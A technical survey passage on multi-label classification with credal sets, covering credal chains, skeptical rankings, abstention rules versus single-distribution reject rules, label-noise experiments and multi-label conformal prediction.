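Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2021) extend chains to credal sets in *Multi-label Chaining with Imprecise Probabilities*. Each step gives a probability interval for a label, and the chain marks the label with a star if the interval contains one half. They propose two ways to continue the chain after a starred label.

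Imprecise branching tries both values of every starred label and keeps the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. In the example, the second label's probability is 0.1 on one branch and 0.6 on the other, so its interval is 0.1 to 0.6 and the chain returns (\*, \*).

Marginalisation averages over the starred label instead. The second label's probability is then 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q), which ranges from 0.25 to 0.375, so the chain returns (\*, 0).

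Both answers are more cautious than the exact one, which is 10, because of the order of the labels. A chain that starts with the second label predicts 0 for it. The first label then has a probability of at least 0.405/0.625 ≈ 0.65, so the chain returns 10 without abstaining. Chains usually order the labels at random, so some abstentions may come from the order rather than a lack of data.

The stars don't protect against every early mistake either. Suppose the first label has a probability between 0.52 and 0.58, and the second applies with probability 0.55 if the first does and 0.95 if it doesn't. Both strategies predict 1 for both labels, without a star. But 11 has a probability of at most 0.58 × 0.55 ≈ 0.32, while 01 has at least 0.42 × 0.95 ≈ 0.40. The chain returns a vector that is never optimal, so neither strategy is skeptical in the strict sense. They guard against poorly estimated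 probabilities, but not against errors caused by fixing each label before considering the next.

A chain that branches on starred labels can still predict a later label. Carranza-Alarcon and Destercke (2021) give an example in the slides of their talk, *Multi-label Chaining using Naive Credal Classifier*, where a fifth label follows two starred ones. The four branches give it intervals of 0.73 to 0.80, 0.53 to 0.59, 0.64 to 0.72 and 0.63 to 0.85. All four lie above one half, so the chain predicts 1 whatever values the starred labels take.

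### Chains with the naive credal classifier

Branching on ten starred labels means trying 1,024 combinations. The naive credal classifier avoids this because it treats earlier labels as independent features given the current one. Its bounds are then products with one factor per earlier label, so the program can pick the worse value of each starred label separately.

Suppose the features of a new case have left the first label with a star, and the chain predicts the second label from the first alone. There are 20 training cases. The second label applies in 8 of them, 2 of which also have the first label. It doesn't apply in the other 12, 9 of which have the first label. With s = 1, the lower probability of the second label when the first applies is

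$$\left(1 + \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{(9+1)/(12+1)}{2/(8+1)}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.16$$

The imaginary case counts against the second label in both fractions. Counting it in favour of the label instead gives the upper probability, 0.24. If the first label doesn't apply, the same calculation gives a range of 0.59 to 0.69. Branching therefore gives a range of 0.16 to 0.69, and the second label gets a star too.

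Marginalisation is even simpler. A starred label's factor drops out of the product, because the probability that the label is either 0 or 1 is 1. Here that leaves only the class frequency, 8/20 = 0.4, so the chain predicts 0. The result is a single number, not an interval, because the method uses precise class frequencies and all its imprecision comes from the features and earlier labels. It also doesn't depend on q, so a first label that is almost decided has no more influence than one that is completely open.

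The computation needed for m labels grows in proportion to m with marginalisation and, at worst, to m² with branching. Both strategies are harder to compute with other models, and Carranza-Alarcon and Destercke list finding efficient general methods as an open problem.

### Chains with missing labels

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke tested the chains on six data sets with between 6 and 174 labels. They deleted 0 to 80 per cent of the training labels at random and varied s from 0 (ordinary naive Bayes) to 5.5. They measured completeness, the share of labels without a star, and set accuracy, the share of cases in which every label without a star is right. Set accuracy therefore counts an answer made entirely of stars as correct.

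Set accuracy rose as more labels went missing, because the chains abstained more. On the Emotions dataset, with s = 5.5 and 40 per cent of labels missing, set accuracy was above 65 per cent and completeness was below 50 per cent. The published charts show results for branching, and the trends for marginalisation were similar.

These scores can't distinguish abstaining on difficult labels from abstaining on any labels at all. Suppose a classifier gets each of six labels right 80 per cent of the time, independently. All six are right in 26 per cent of cases, but any given three are right in 51 per cent, so a program that starred three labels at random would nearly double its set accuracy. To show that the program stars the difficult labels, the experiment would need the precise chain's accuracy on the starred labels, which is the comparison Antonucci and Corani made.

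The slides add that randomly missing labels hardly affected the precise chain. This isn't surprising, since random deletion leaves the frequencies about the same on average. But it means the credal chains grew more cautious while the precise one was not getting much worse. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke also found the accuracy rather low to begin with, especially on a data set about yeast genes. They suspect the cause is the naive independence assumptions, which may cancel much of the benefit of chaining.

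### Rankings

Some applications need the labels ranked from most to least relevant. A librarian checking suggested keywords, for example, would start at the top. The usual loss for a ranking counts the pairs in which a label that doesn't apply comes before one that does.

Take two labels i and j. Placing i first is a mistake if only j applies, and placing j first is a mistake if only i applies. The difference between the two expected losses is

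$$P(Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) - P(Y_i = 0, Y_j = 1) = P(Y_i = 1) - P(Y_j = 1)$$

because the probability that both apply cancels out. With a single distribution, the best ranking therefore sorts the labels by probability, however they depend on one another.

Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen extend this to credal sets. Let D be the set of pairs (i, j) that ranking σ places in the order i, j and ranking σ′ places in the order j, i. Under maximality, σ beats σ′ if

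$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{(i,j) \in D} \big[ P(Y_i = 1) - P(Y_j = 1) \big] > 0$$

Suppose label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, B between 0.5 and 0.7, and C between 0.1 and 0.3, and each can vary separately. The lowest possible value of A's probability minus C's is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the lowest for B minus C is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. For A minus B it is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and for B minus A it is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

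| Ranking | Beaten by | Lowest sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | – |
| B, A, C | none | – |
| A, C, B | A, B, C | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | B, A, C | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | A, B, C | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | B, A, C | 0.5 |

C comes last, and the order of A and B is undetermined. If A were 0.1 more probable than B in every distribution in the credal set, the only remaining ranking would be A, B, C. Comparing intervals can miss this relationship between A and B, so for general credal sets it gives only an outer approximation, as it does under Hamming loss.

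### What the ranking search costs

There are m! rankings of m labels, so the exact search is much harder than under Hamming loss. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen test each set of disagreements only once, which takes 18 tests instead of 30 with three labels. For example, a single test can show that A should come before both B and C rather than after both, whichever of B and C comes first.

They report that, with seven labels, plain enumeration takes 1,625,702,400 comparisons and their method takes 179,168,816. The first number is the square of 8!, so both figures seem to be for eight labels. They conjecture that the number of comparisons their method needs grows at most as (m!)^1.8, where m is the number of labels. They concede that even one prediction would take a long time on a modern computer.

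The printed algorithm also needs a correction. It collects every ranking that wins a comparison, but it should delete every ranking that loses one. In the example, the algorithm would include (A, C, B) in the answer because that ranking beats (C, A, B), even though it loses to (A, B, C).

The problem is much easier if the labels have independent intervals. Maximality and E-admissibility then agree, and a ranking is retained if it never places a label A before a label B when B's lower probability exceeds A's upper probability. Except when there are ties, comparing the intervals in pairs is enough.

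Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen give each label a range of possible positions and state that every ranking that fits these ranges is optimal under some distribution. This claim fails with four labels. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, B of 0.2 to 0.4, and C and D of 0.1 to 0.9. A can take positions 1 to 3 and B positions 2 to 4, so the order C, B, A, D fits the ranges. But A is always more probable than B, so C, A, B, D is a better ranking. A program should therefore store which pairs of labels have a decided order, not the range of positions.

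The paper contains theory and approximate algorithms but leaves experiments to future work, so it doesn't show how often real credal sets would leave a ranking undetermined or whether users would find the partial order helpful.

Moral García, García Castellano and colleagues (2021) instead use credal sets to construct decision trees in *Using Credal C4.5 for Calibrated Label Ranking in Multi-Label Classification*. Calibrated label ranking trains a binary classifier for every pair of labels, 45 of them for ten labels, and combines their decisions into a ranking. Trees built with imprecise probabilities make these pairwise decisions, and the user still gets one complete ranking.

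### F-measure and Jaccard loss

Two other common scores measure the overlap between the set of predicted labels and the set of true labels. The F-measure is twice the number of shared labels, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The Jaccard score is the number of shared labels divided by the number of labels in either set, and Jaccard loss is 1 minus that score. Neither score splits into a separate term for each label.

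Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen note that, with a single distribution and independent labels, finding the best prediction is tractable for both. They give no corresponding result for credal sets, and the shortcut of comparing each interval with one half doesn't work for either.

Suppose two independent labels have probabilities of 0.6 and p, with p below one half. The best prediction is 10 under both Hamming loss and exact match. The expected F-measure is 0.6 − 0.2p for 10 and about 0.4 + 0.47p for 11, so 11 is better once p exceeds 0.3. More generally, adding the second label raises the expected F-measure when its probability is more than half that of the first, so the cut-off for one label depends on the probability of the other.

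If p runs from 0.2 to 0.45, the whole interval is below one half, so a skeptical classifier answers (1, 0) under Hamming loss or exact match. Under the F-measure, 10 is best at one end of the interval and 11 at the other, so the same credal set gives (1, \*). A designer who used the one-half rule with the F-measure would drop a label that may belong in the best answer.

### Work since 2023

Newer research on credal prediction has mostly focused on problems other than multi-label classification. In September 2026, Wang and Chau listed the credal predictors developed in deep learning: decalibration, several kinds of ensemble, credal Bayesian neural networks and predictors for inputs that are themselves intervals. They describe none of these as a multi-label method. Basic questions remain open even for a single label with several classes. González-García and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison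 in which the best-justified measures of credal uncertainty worked only for two classes.

Some multi-label work may exist under other names. For example, the credal concept bottleneck models described earlier give an interval for each of several attributes of a text, which is close to binary relevance with credal sets. Direct successors to the credal tree, the credal chains or the skeptical rankings seem rare, if any exist. The tests for exact match and rankings don't depend on where the credal set comes from, so a designer could apply them to an ensemble of multi-label neural networks, though how well that would work is an open question.

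## Credal abstention tested against rejection by a single distribution

A precise classifier can also abstain, by skipping every label whose probability is close to one half. This requires one probability per label and no credal set. A credal set is worth the extra work only if it makes the classifier better at skipping labels it would otherwise get wrong.

### A price for each blank

The simplest way to abstain with one distribution is the reject rule, which researchers have studied since 1970. The designer picks a margin γ between 0 and ½. The classifier answers 1 if the probability p that the label is 1 is above ½ + γ, answers 0 if p is at most ½ − γ, and otherwise abstains. With γ = 0.15, it abstains when p is between 0.35 and 0.65.

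Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, derive the decision to abstain from a loss function. Their loss adds a penalty for blanks to the ordinary loss on the labels that the classifier does predict:

$$L(\hat y, y) = \ell(\hat y_D, y_D) + f(a)$$

Here D is the set of predicted labels and a is the number of blanks. Suppose ℓ is Hamming loss and every blank costs the same price c, so that f(a) = ca. Each label is then a separate choice between three options. Answering 1 has an expected loss of 1 − p, answering 0 has an expected loss of p, and a blank costs c. The better of the two answers costs the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when

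$$\min(p,\, 1-p) \le c$$

and abstain otherwise. Apart from ties, this is the reject rule with γ = ½ − c. A price of 0.35 gives the margin of 0.15 above, and at a price of one half or more the classifier never abstains.

Nguyen and Hüllermeier also consider a penalty that grows more slowly with each additional blank, f(a) = amc/(m + a) for a blanks among m labels. Whether to skip one label then depends on how many others are skipped. With two labels and c = 0.6, the first blank adds 0.4 to the loss and the second adds 0.2. If the better answer for each label has a 0.38 chance of being wrong, skipping one label raises the total expected loss from 0.76 to 0.78, but skipping both lowers it to 0.60. To find the best number of blanks, a program sorts the labels by certainty and compares the total expected loss at every possible cut-off.

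Precise classifiers also have efficient algorithms for ranking loss and the F-measure, provided the labels are independent. In both cases, the best partial answer includes predictions for the most and least probable labels and abstains on a block in between. Precise classifiers have an advantage under the F-measure because the credal methods described earlier have no algorithm for it.

In tests on six data sets with up to 174 labels, partial abstention often gave a much lower total loss than answering everything or skipping everything. The rule minimises this total, so the result mainly confirms that the underlying logistic regression gave usable probabilities.

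### The same estimate from more data

The reject rule and partial abstention depend only on the estimated probabilities. The estimate is 0.6 whether a label applied in 3 of 5 similar cases or in 300 of 500, so no choice of γ or c can make the classifier abstain in one situation and answer in the other. Walley's model with s = 2 abstains when there are 5 cases and answers when there are 500.

A credal classifier can also answer where a reject rule abstains. Suppose a label's true probability is 0.51. With γ = 0.15, the reject rule abstains however much data it has, while a credal classifier with enough data answers 1 and is wrong 49 per cent of the time. They differ because the reject rule abstains when an answer is likely to be wrong for any reason, and the credal rule does so when another plausible distribution would change the answer.

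In practice, the estimates may shift as the training data grow, so a reject rule can respond to sample size by accident, with no guarantee that it responds in the right direction.

### Counting errors and blanks

To compare these approaches, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke use completeness, the measure from the chain experiments, together with incorrectness, which is the error rate on the labels that the classifier predicts:

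$$\text{incorrectness} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{labels predicted}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{labels predicted}}{m}$$

A classifier that predicts four of six labels and gets one wrong has an incorrectness of 25 per cent and a completeness of 67 per cent. Unlike the utility scores for single-label answers, these measures don't assign a value to an abstention.

If the classifier predicts nothing, its incorrectness is zero by convention, which can make the average misleadingly low. Suppose one case gets six predictions, two of them wrong, and another gets six abstentions. The average incorrectness is then 17 per cent, although a third of the predictions were wrong.

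The measures also give a correct 0 as much credit as a correct 1, which matters when most labels rarely apply. These are the data sets in the experiments:

| Data set | Contents | Cases | Labels | Share of labels that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | music | 593 | 6 | 31% |
| Scene | images | 2,407 | 6 | 18% |
| Yeast | genes | 2,417 | 14 | 30% |
| CAL500 | music | 502 | 174 | 15% |
| Medical | text | 978 | 45 | 3% |
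| Flags | images | 194 | 7 | 49% |

The last column also gives the error rate of a program that always answers 0. On Medical, such a program has full completeness and an incorrectness of only 3 per cent, but it finds no labels.

### Missing and wrong labels

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022) corrupted the training labels of the Emotions, Scene and Yeast datasets in several ways. They gave each label its own naive credal classifier, so comparing each probability interval with one half was exact. They varied s from 0 to 5.5.

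They first deleted up to 80 per cent of the labels at random. As more labels went missing, the credal classifiers predicted fewer labels and made fewer mistakes on those they did predict. On Emotions with 80 per cent missing, each classifier had only about 107 labelled songs to learn from. A slight imprecision of s = 0.5 kept completeness at about 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent gain in correct predictions. On Yeast, any gain required much more imprecision.

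The Emotions result suggests that the classifier skipped difficult labels, since skipping a random fifth of them would have left the error rate unchanged. If the gain means five percentage points, naive Bayes's error rate must have been roughly 25 points higher on the skipped labels than on the rest.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke then flipped between 10 and 60 per cent of the labels from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In a third test, they replaced 40 to 80 per cent of the labels with random draws that came up 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Imprecision limited the rise in errors when labels were flipped. Under random replacement, the credal predictions were more accurate than the precise ones at every level of noise. In both tests, these gains came with lower completeness.

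In a 2020 talk, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke charted results from an earlier test on Yeast, with up to half the labels reversed. The chart's incorrectness axis runs from 25 to 50 per cent. Most of that range is above 30 per cent, the error rate from predicting 0 for every label when the test labels are uncorrupted.

Credal abstention and the reject rule behaved similarly when labels were reversed, but the reject rule reacted poorly to missing labels and random replacement. The effect on label frequencies helps to explain the difference. If a label applies in 80 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of its values are reversed, its observed frequency falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. This moves the estimate towards one half, so the reject rule responds. Random deletion leaves the frequency about the same and reduces only the counts, so it affects the credal interval but not the reject rule.

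Random replacement can push an estimate past one half. If a label applies in 30 per cent of cases, replacing 80 per cent of its values with draws that are 1 with probability 0.8 raises the observed frequency to 0.70. A reject rule with γ = 0.15 then predicts 1. With enough cases, Walley's model would too, because it counts a wrong label as evidence like any other. Since the credal classifier can't recognise false labels, its advantage in this test probably comes from the extra width that having many features adds to the naive credal classifier's interval.

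The reject rule also relied on naive Bayes probabilities, which are often too close to 0 or 1. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke report that it failed to abstain on difficult cases even with γ = 0.45. At that setting, the classifier answers only when p is above 0.95 or at most 0.05. If the probabilities were accurate, at most about 5 per cent of its answers would be wrong. The failure therefore suggests that the probabilities were overconfident. Recalibrating them on held-out data might correct this, but the study doesn't include a recalibrated classifier.

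### Training on less data

The most direct test of the effect of sample size used all six data sets. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke trained on 10 to 90 per cent of the cases, tested on the rest, and repeated each split 50 times. They compared credal abstention with the reject rule and with both of Nguyen and Hüllermeier's penalties. These alternatives used the single probability from the precise version of the same classifier.

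The naive credal classifier's results matched the theory. It left many labels blank with 10 per cent of the data and far fewer with 90 per cent, and its incorrectness approached that of naive Bayes. The incorrectness curves for the reject rule and partial abstention ran roughly parallel to the precise classifier's, whatever the amount of training data. These two methods performed almost identically, as expected, since they are the same rule when every blank carries the same penalty.

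The amount of imprecision needed for a benefit varied widely between data sets. Yeast needed only a little, while CAL500, with its 174 labels, needed larger values of s at every training size. Someone with a new data set would have to find a suitable s by experiment, using labelled cases that could equally be used to tune γ.

Gaussian discriminant analysis gave mixed results. When both classes shared one covariance, the classifiers that used a single distribution abstained on more labels as the training data grew, the opposite of what a user would want. This is probably because a covariance estimated from few cases makes the classifier overconfident, and its probabilities move towards one half as the estimate improves.

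When each class had its own covariance, the credal version's completeness rose with the amount of data, as expected, but its incorrectness did not follow the usual pattern. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke suggest that small samples make these covariances unstable, which leads to mistakes on the labels the classifier does predict. The credal set covers only the means, so it doesn't account for this source of error.

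The results for credal sum-product networks fit the conclusion worst. For the reasons given earlier, their incorrectness did not steadily approach that of the precise network, and it was often close to the rivals'. On some data sets, such as Medical, the version with epsilon-contamination needed far more imprecision than on others to reduce errors at all.

### Comparing at equal completeness

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke conclude that a set of distributions models uncertainty better than a single one. However, their main charts show only incorrectness, which a classifier can reduce by predicting fewer labels. When the credal classifier makes fewer errors with 10 per cent of the data, it also leaves more labels blank.

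Suppose one method predicts half the labels with an error rate of 10 per cent, and another predicts 80 per cent of them with an error rate of 14 per cent. Neither is better without a price for blanks. With a price of c, and with errors pooled over all cases, the loss per label is

$$\text{completeness} \times \text{incorrectness} + (1 - \text{completeness}) \times c$$

which gives 0.05 + 0.5c for the first method and 0.112 + 0.2c for the second. The first is better if c is below about 0.21, and the second is better if c is above it.

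The appendices report completeness, but in separate charts that plot each measure against the share of data used for training. They give no table of values, so a reader could compare the methods at equal completeness only by eye. The main charts show one selected credal setting beside five settings of each competing method. A fairer test would plot incorrectness against completeness at each training size, with one curve for each method, and pool the errors so that empty predictions don't count as perfect.

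The experiments establish only that the naive credal classifier abstains less as evidence accumulates, while naive Bayes with a fixed probability threshold does not. They do not show which approach makes fewer mistakes for the same number of abstentions.

### A threshold that changes with the sample

A designer could make the reject rule's margin depend on the amount of data. For a single count, this closes the gap completely. If a label applied in n of N cases, Walley's interval contains one half exactly when

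$$\left|\frac{n}{N} - \frac12\right| \le \frac{s}{2N}$$

This is a reject rule with a margin of s/(2N). With s = 2, the margin is 0.2 after five cases and 0.002 after five hundred.

A Bayesian posterior can also respond to sample size. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior over the label's true rate and answers only if there is at least a 95 per cent posterior probability that the rate is on that side of one half. The table compares this rule with the other two:

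| Label applied in | Reject rule, γ = 0.15 | Walley's model, s = 2 | Posterior probability that the rate exceeds ½ | Posterior rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 cases | abstain | abstain | 0.66 | abstain |
| 4 of 5 cases | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | abstain |
| 255 of 500 cases | abstain | 1 | 0.67 | abstain |
| 300 of 500 cases | abstain | 1 | over 0.999 | 1 |

The posterior rule is more cautious than Walley's model because its margin shrinks as 1/√N rather than 1/N. It abstains when a fresh sample could easily favor the opposite prediction.

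A margin that depends only on the total number of training cases is the same for familiar and unusual cases, while the naive credal classifier's interval depends on the training counts for each case's features. A Bayesian can get the same effect by drawing many naive Bayes models from the posterior and checking how often they agree on a label. The 2022 experiments included neither this method nor a margin that shrinks as the sample grows, so they can't show that a credal set does better than either.

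Carranza Alarcón and Destercke themselves suggest a related improvement, a penalty for blanks that depends on N and vanishes as N grows. As stated, this would do the opposite of what they want. With no penalty, leaving an uncertain label blank is always at least as good as answering it. For the blanks to disappear, the penalty has to rise to one half.

Even with all the information it could get, a classifier should abstain on labels that are close to a coin toss if the penalty for a blank, c, is less than half the penalty for an error, which is set to 1. A designer who wants protection against both randomness and ignorance can combine the rules. The classifier then answers 1 only if the lower probability of 1 is above 1 − c, and 0 only if the upper probability is below c. With c = 0.35, it answers 1 for the interval from 0.70 to 0.85 but abstains on both 0.598 to 0.602 and 0.60 to 0.80.

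### How accurate will the answer be?

A user can't tell from a partial vector alone how accurate it is likely to be. Suppose a classifier outputs (1, \*, 0), with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 that the first label applies and between 0.1 and 0.4 that the third does. Both answers are more likely right than wrong under every distribution in the credal set. But if the two probabilities can vary separately, the expected number of errors in these two answers ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. Someone has to compute such a range from the set for the chosen measure of accuracy and report it, and the range is only as reliable as the set.

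Park and Read study how to give users a single figure of this kind, the expected accuracy of a predicted vector, using one distribution over all the vectors. The right figure depends on the accuracy measure. In their three-label table, the best vector under Hamming loss differs from the best under exact match, and a third vector, 110, has the highest expected Jaccard score, 0.42.

A threshold on the probability of the whole vector is a poor substitute because, as Park and Read point out, any one combination of labels rarely has a high probability. Ten independent labels that are each 95 per cent certain give a vector with a probability of only 0.60, which a threshold of 0.9 would reject.

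Learned distributions aren't exact, so Park and Read tested seven ways of turning a distribution's shape into a confidence score. Three were robust and correlated with expected accuracy. Any of the seven was enough to estimate the share of correct labels, but a combination worked best for exact match and the Jaccard score.

### Conformal prediction with several labels

Conformal prediction also gives users a number with a guarantee. *Scaling Multi-Label Conformal Prediction with Label Interactions* treats every label vector as a single class and scores how badly each vector fits the classifier's output. The simplest score sums the differences between the output and the vector and adds a penalty λ for each pair of labels in the vector that never occurred together in training.

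Suppose a classifier outputs (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) and the calibration data give a threshold of 1.0. Vector 110 scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, and 100 scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. All the other vectors score more than 1, so the method returns these two. If the first two labels had never occurred together and λ were 0.5, then 110 would score 1.2, and the method would return only 100 at the same threshold.

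The usual conformal guarantee then applies to whole vectors. If the cases are exchangeable, then on average the returned set contains the true vector at least as often as the user requires. Credal abstention has no such guarantee unless the credal set contains the true distribution.

Handling each label separately is simpler, but it weakens the guarantee or makes it harder to satisfy. In *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025) use a language model to detect several kinds of toxicity in online comments, with prediction sets that are valid for each label separately. If six labels each have a 90 per cent guarantee, the guarantee for all six together can be as low as 40 per cent. To guarantee 90 per cent for a whole vector of 20 labels, a designer can allow each label an error rate of only 0.5 per cent. The method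 then needs at least 199 calibration cases before it can rule out any value of any label.

Recent work has made the sets smaller. Katsios and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Incorporating Structural Penalties in Multi-label Conformal Prediction*, favour vectors that resemble previously observed ones and have a similar number of labels. This reduced the average set size by 30 per cent on Emotions and 39 per cent on Yeast compared with their earlier method. Chatzipapadopoulou (2025), in *Ensemble Learning in Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Label Prediction*, combined several conformal classifiers and also got smaller sets with valid coverage on datasets including Emotions and Yeast.

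Other methods return a single list of labels instead of a set of vectors. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes one whose list counts as correct only if it includes every true label. Such a list is equivalent to a partial vector with zeros for the labels it omits, which are ruled out, and stars for the labels it includes, which are not confirmed.

A weaker target is to limit the share of true labels that the list misses. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tests this on photos. The classifier lists every label whose estimated probability reaches a threshold, which is set using calibration data to keep the share of missed labels at 10 per cent or less. If a patient has ten conditions, such a list could miss one and still meet the target.

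### An average guarantee and a single case

Conformal guarantees hold on average over new cases, and the standard ones also average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn, so the error with a particular calibration set can exceed the target. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) reports simulations in which the average error met the target, but the error in 21 per cent of individual trials exceeded it. The error exceeded the target even more often when the method had to limit missed labels on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos with several labels each. More conservative methods reduce this risk, usually by returning larger sets.

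Average coverage can hide poor coverage on the cases where the classifier is unsure. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports an example with one label per image. A standard method met its target by covering the right class in 93 per cent of 17,778 images. It returned more than one class for only ten images, and covered the right class in six of them. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the overall figure is little guide to coverage in those cases. An adaptive version returned several classes for 1,244 images and reached at least 94 per cent coverage in every group of reasonable size.

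A shortage of training data affects conformal sets indirectly. The classifier makes larger errors on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold for every new case. One patient's set may be large because the disease is unpredictable or because the hospital has seen few similar patients, and its size doesn't show which. Credal intervals are meant to separate these two causes.

The guarantee also depends on the calibration labels being like the ones the user cares about. With 30 per cent of the calibration labels reversed, as in the noise experiments, the sets cover the corrupted labels at the promised rate but may cover the true labels at a different rate.

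Both lines of research use the Emotions and Yeast datasets, but the conformal studies report coverage and set size, while Carranza Alarcón and Destercke report incorrectness and completeness. Comparing their results would require counting how often the credal classifier's partial vectors contain the true vector, and how many full vectors each partial vector stands for.
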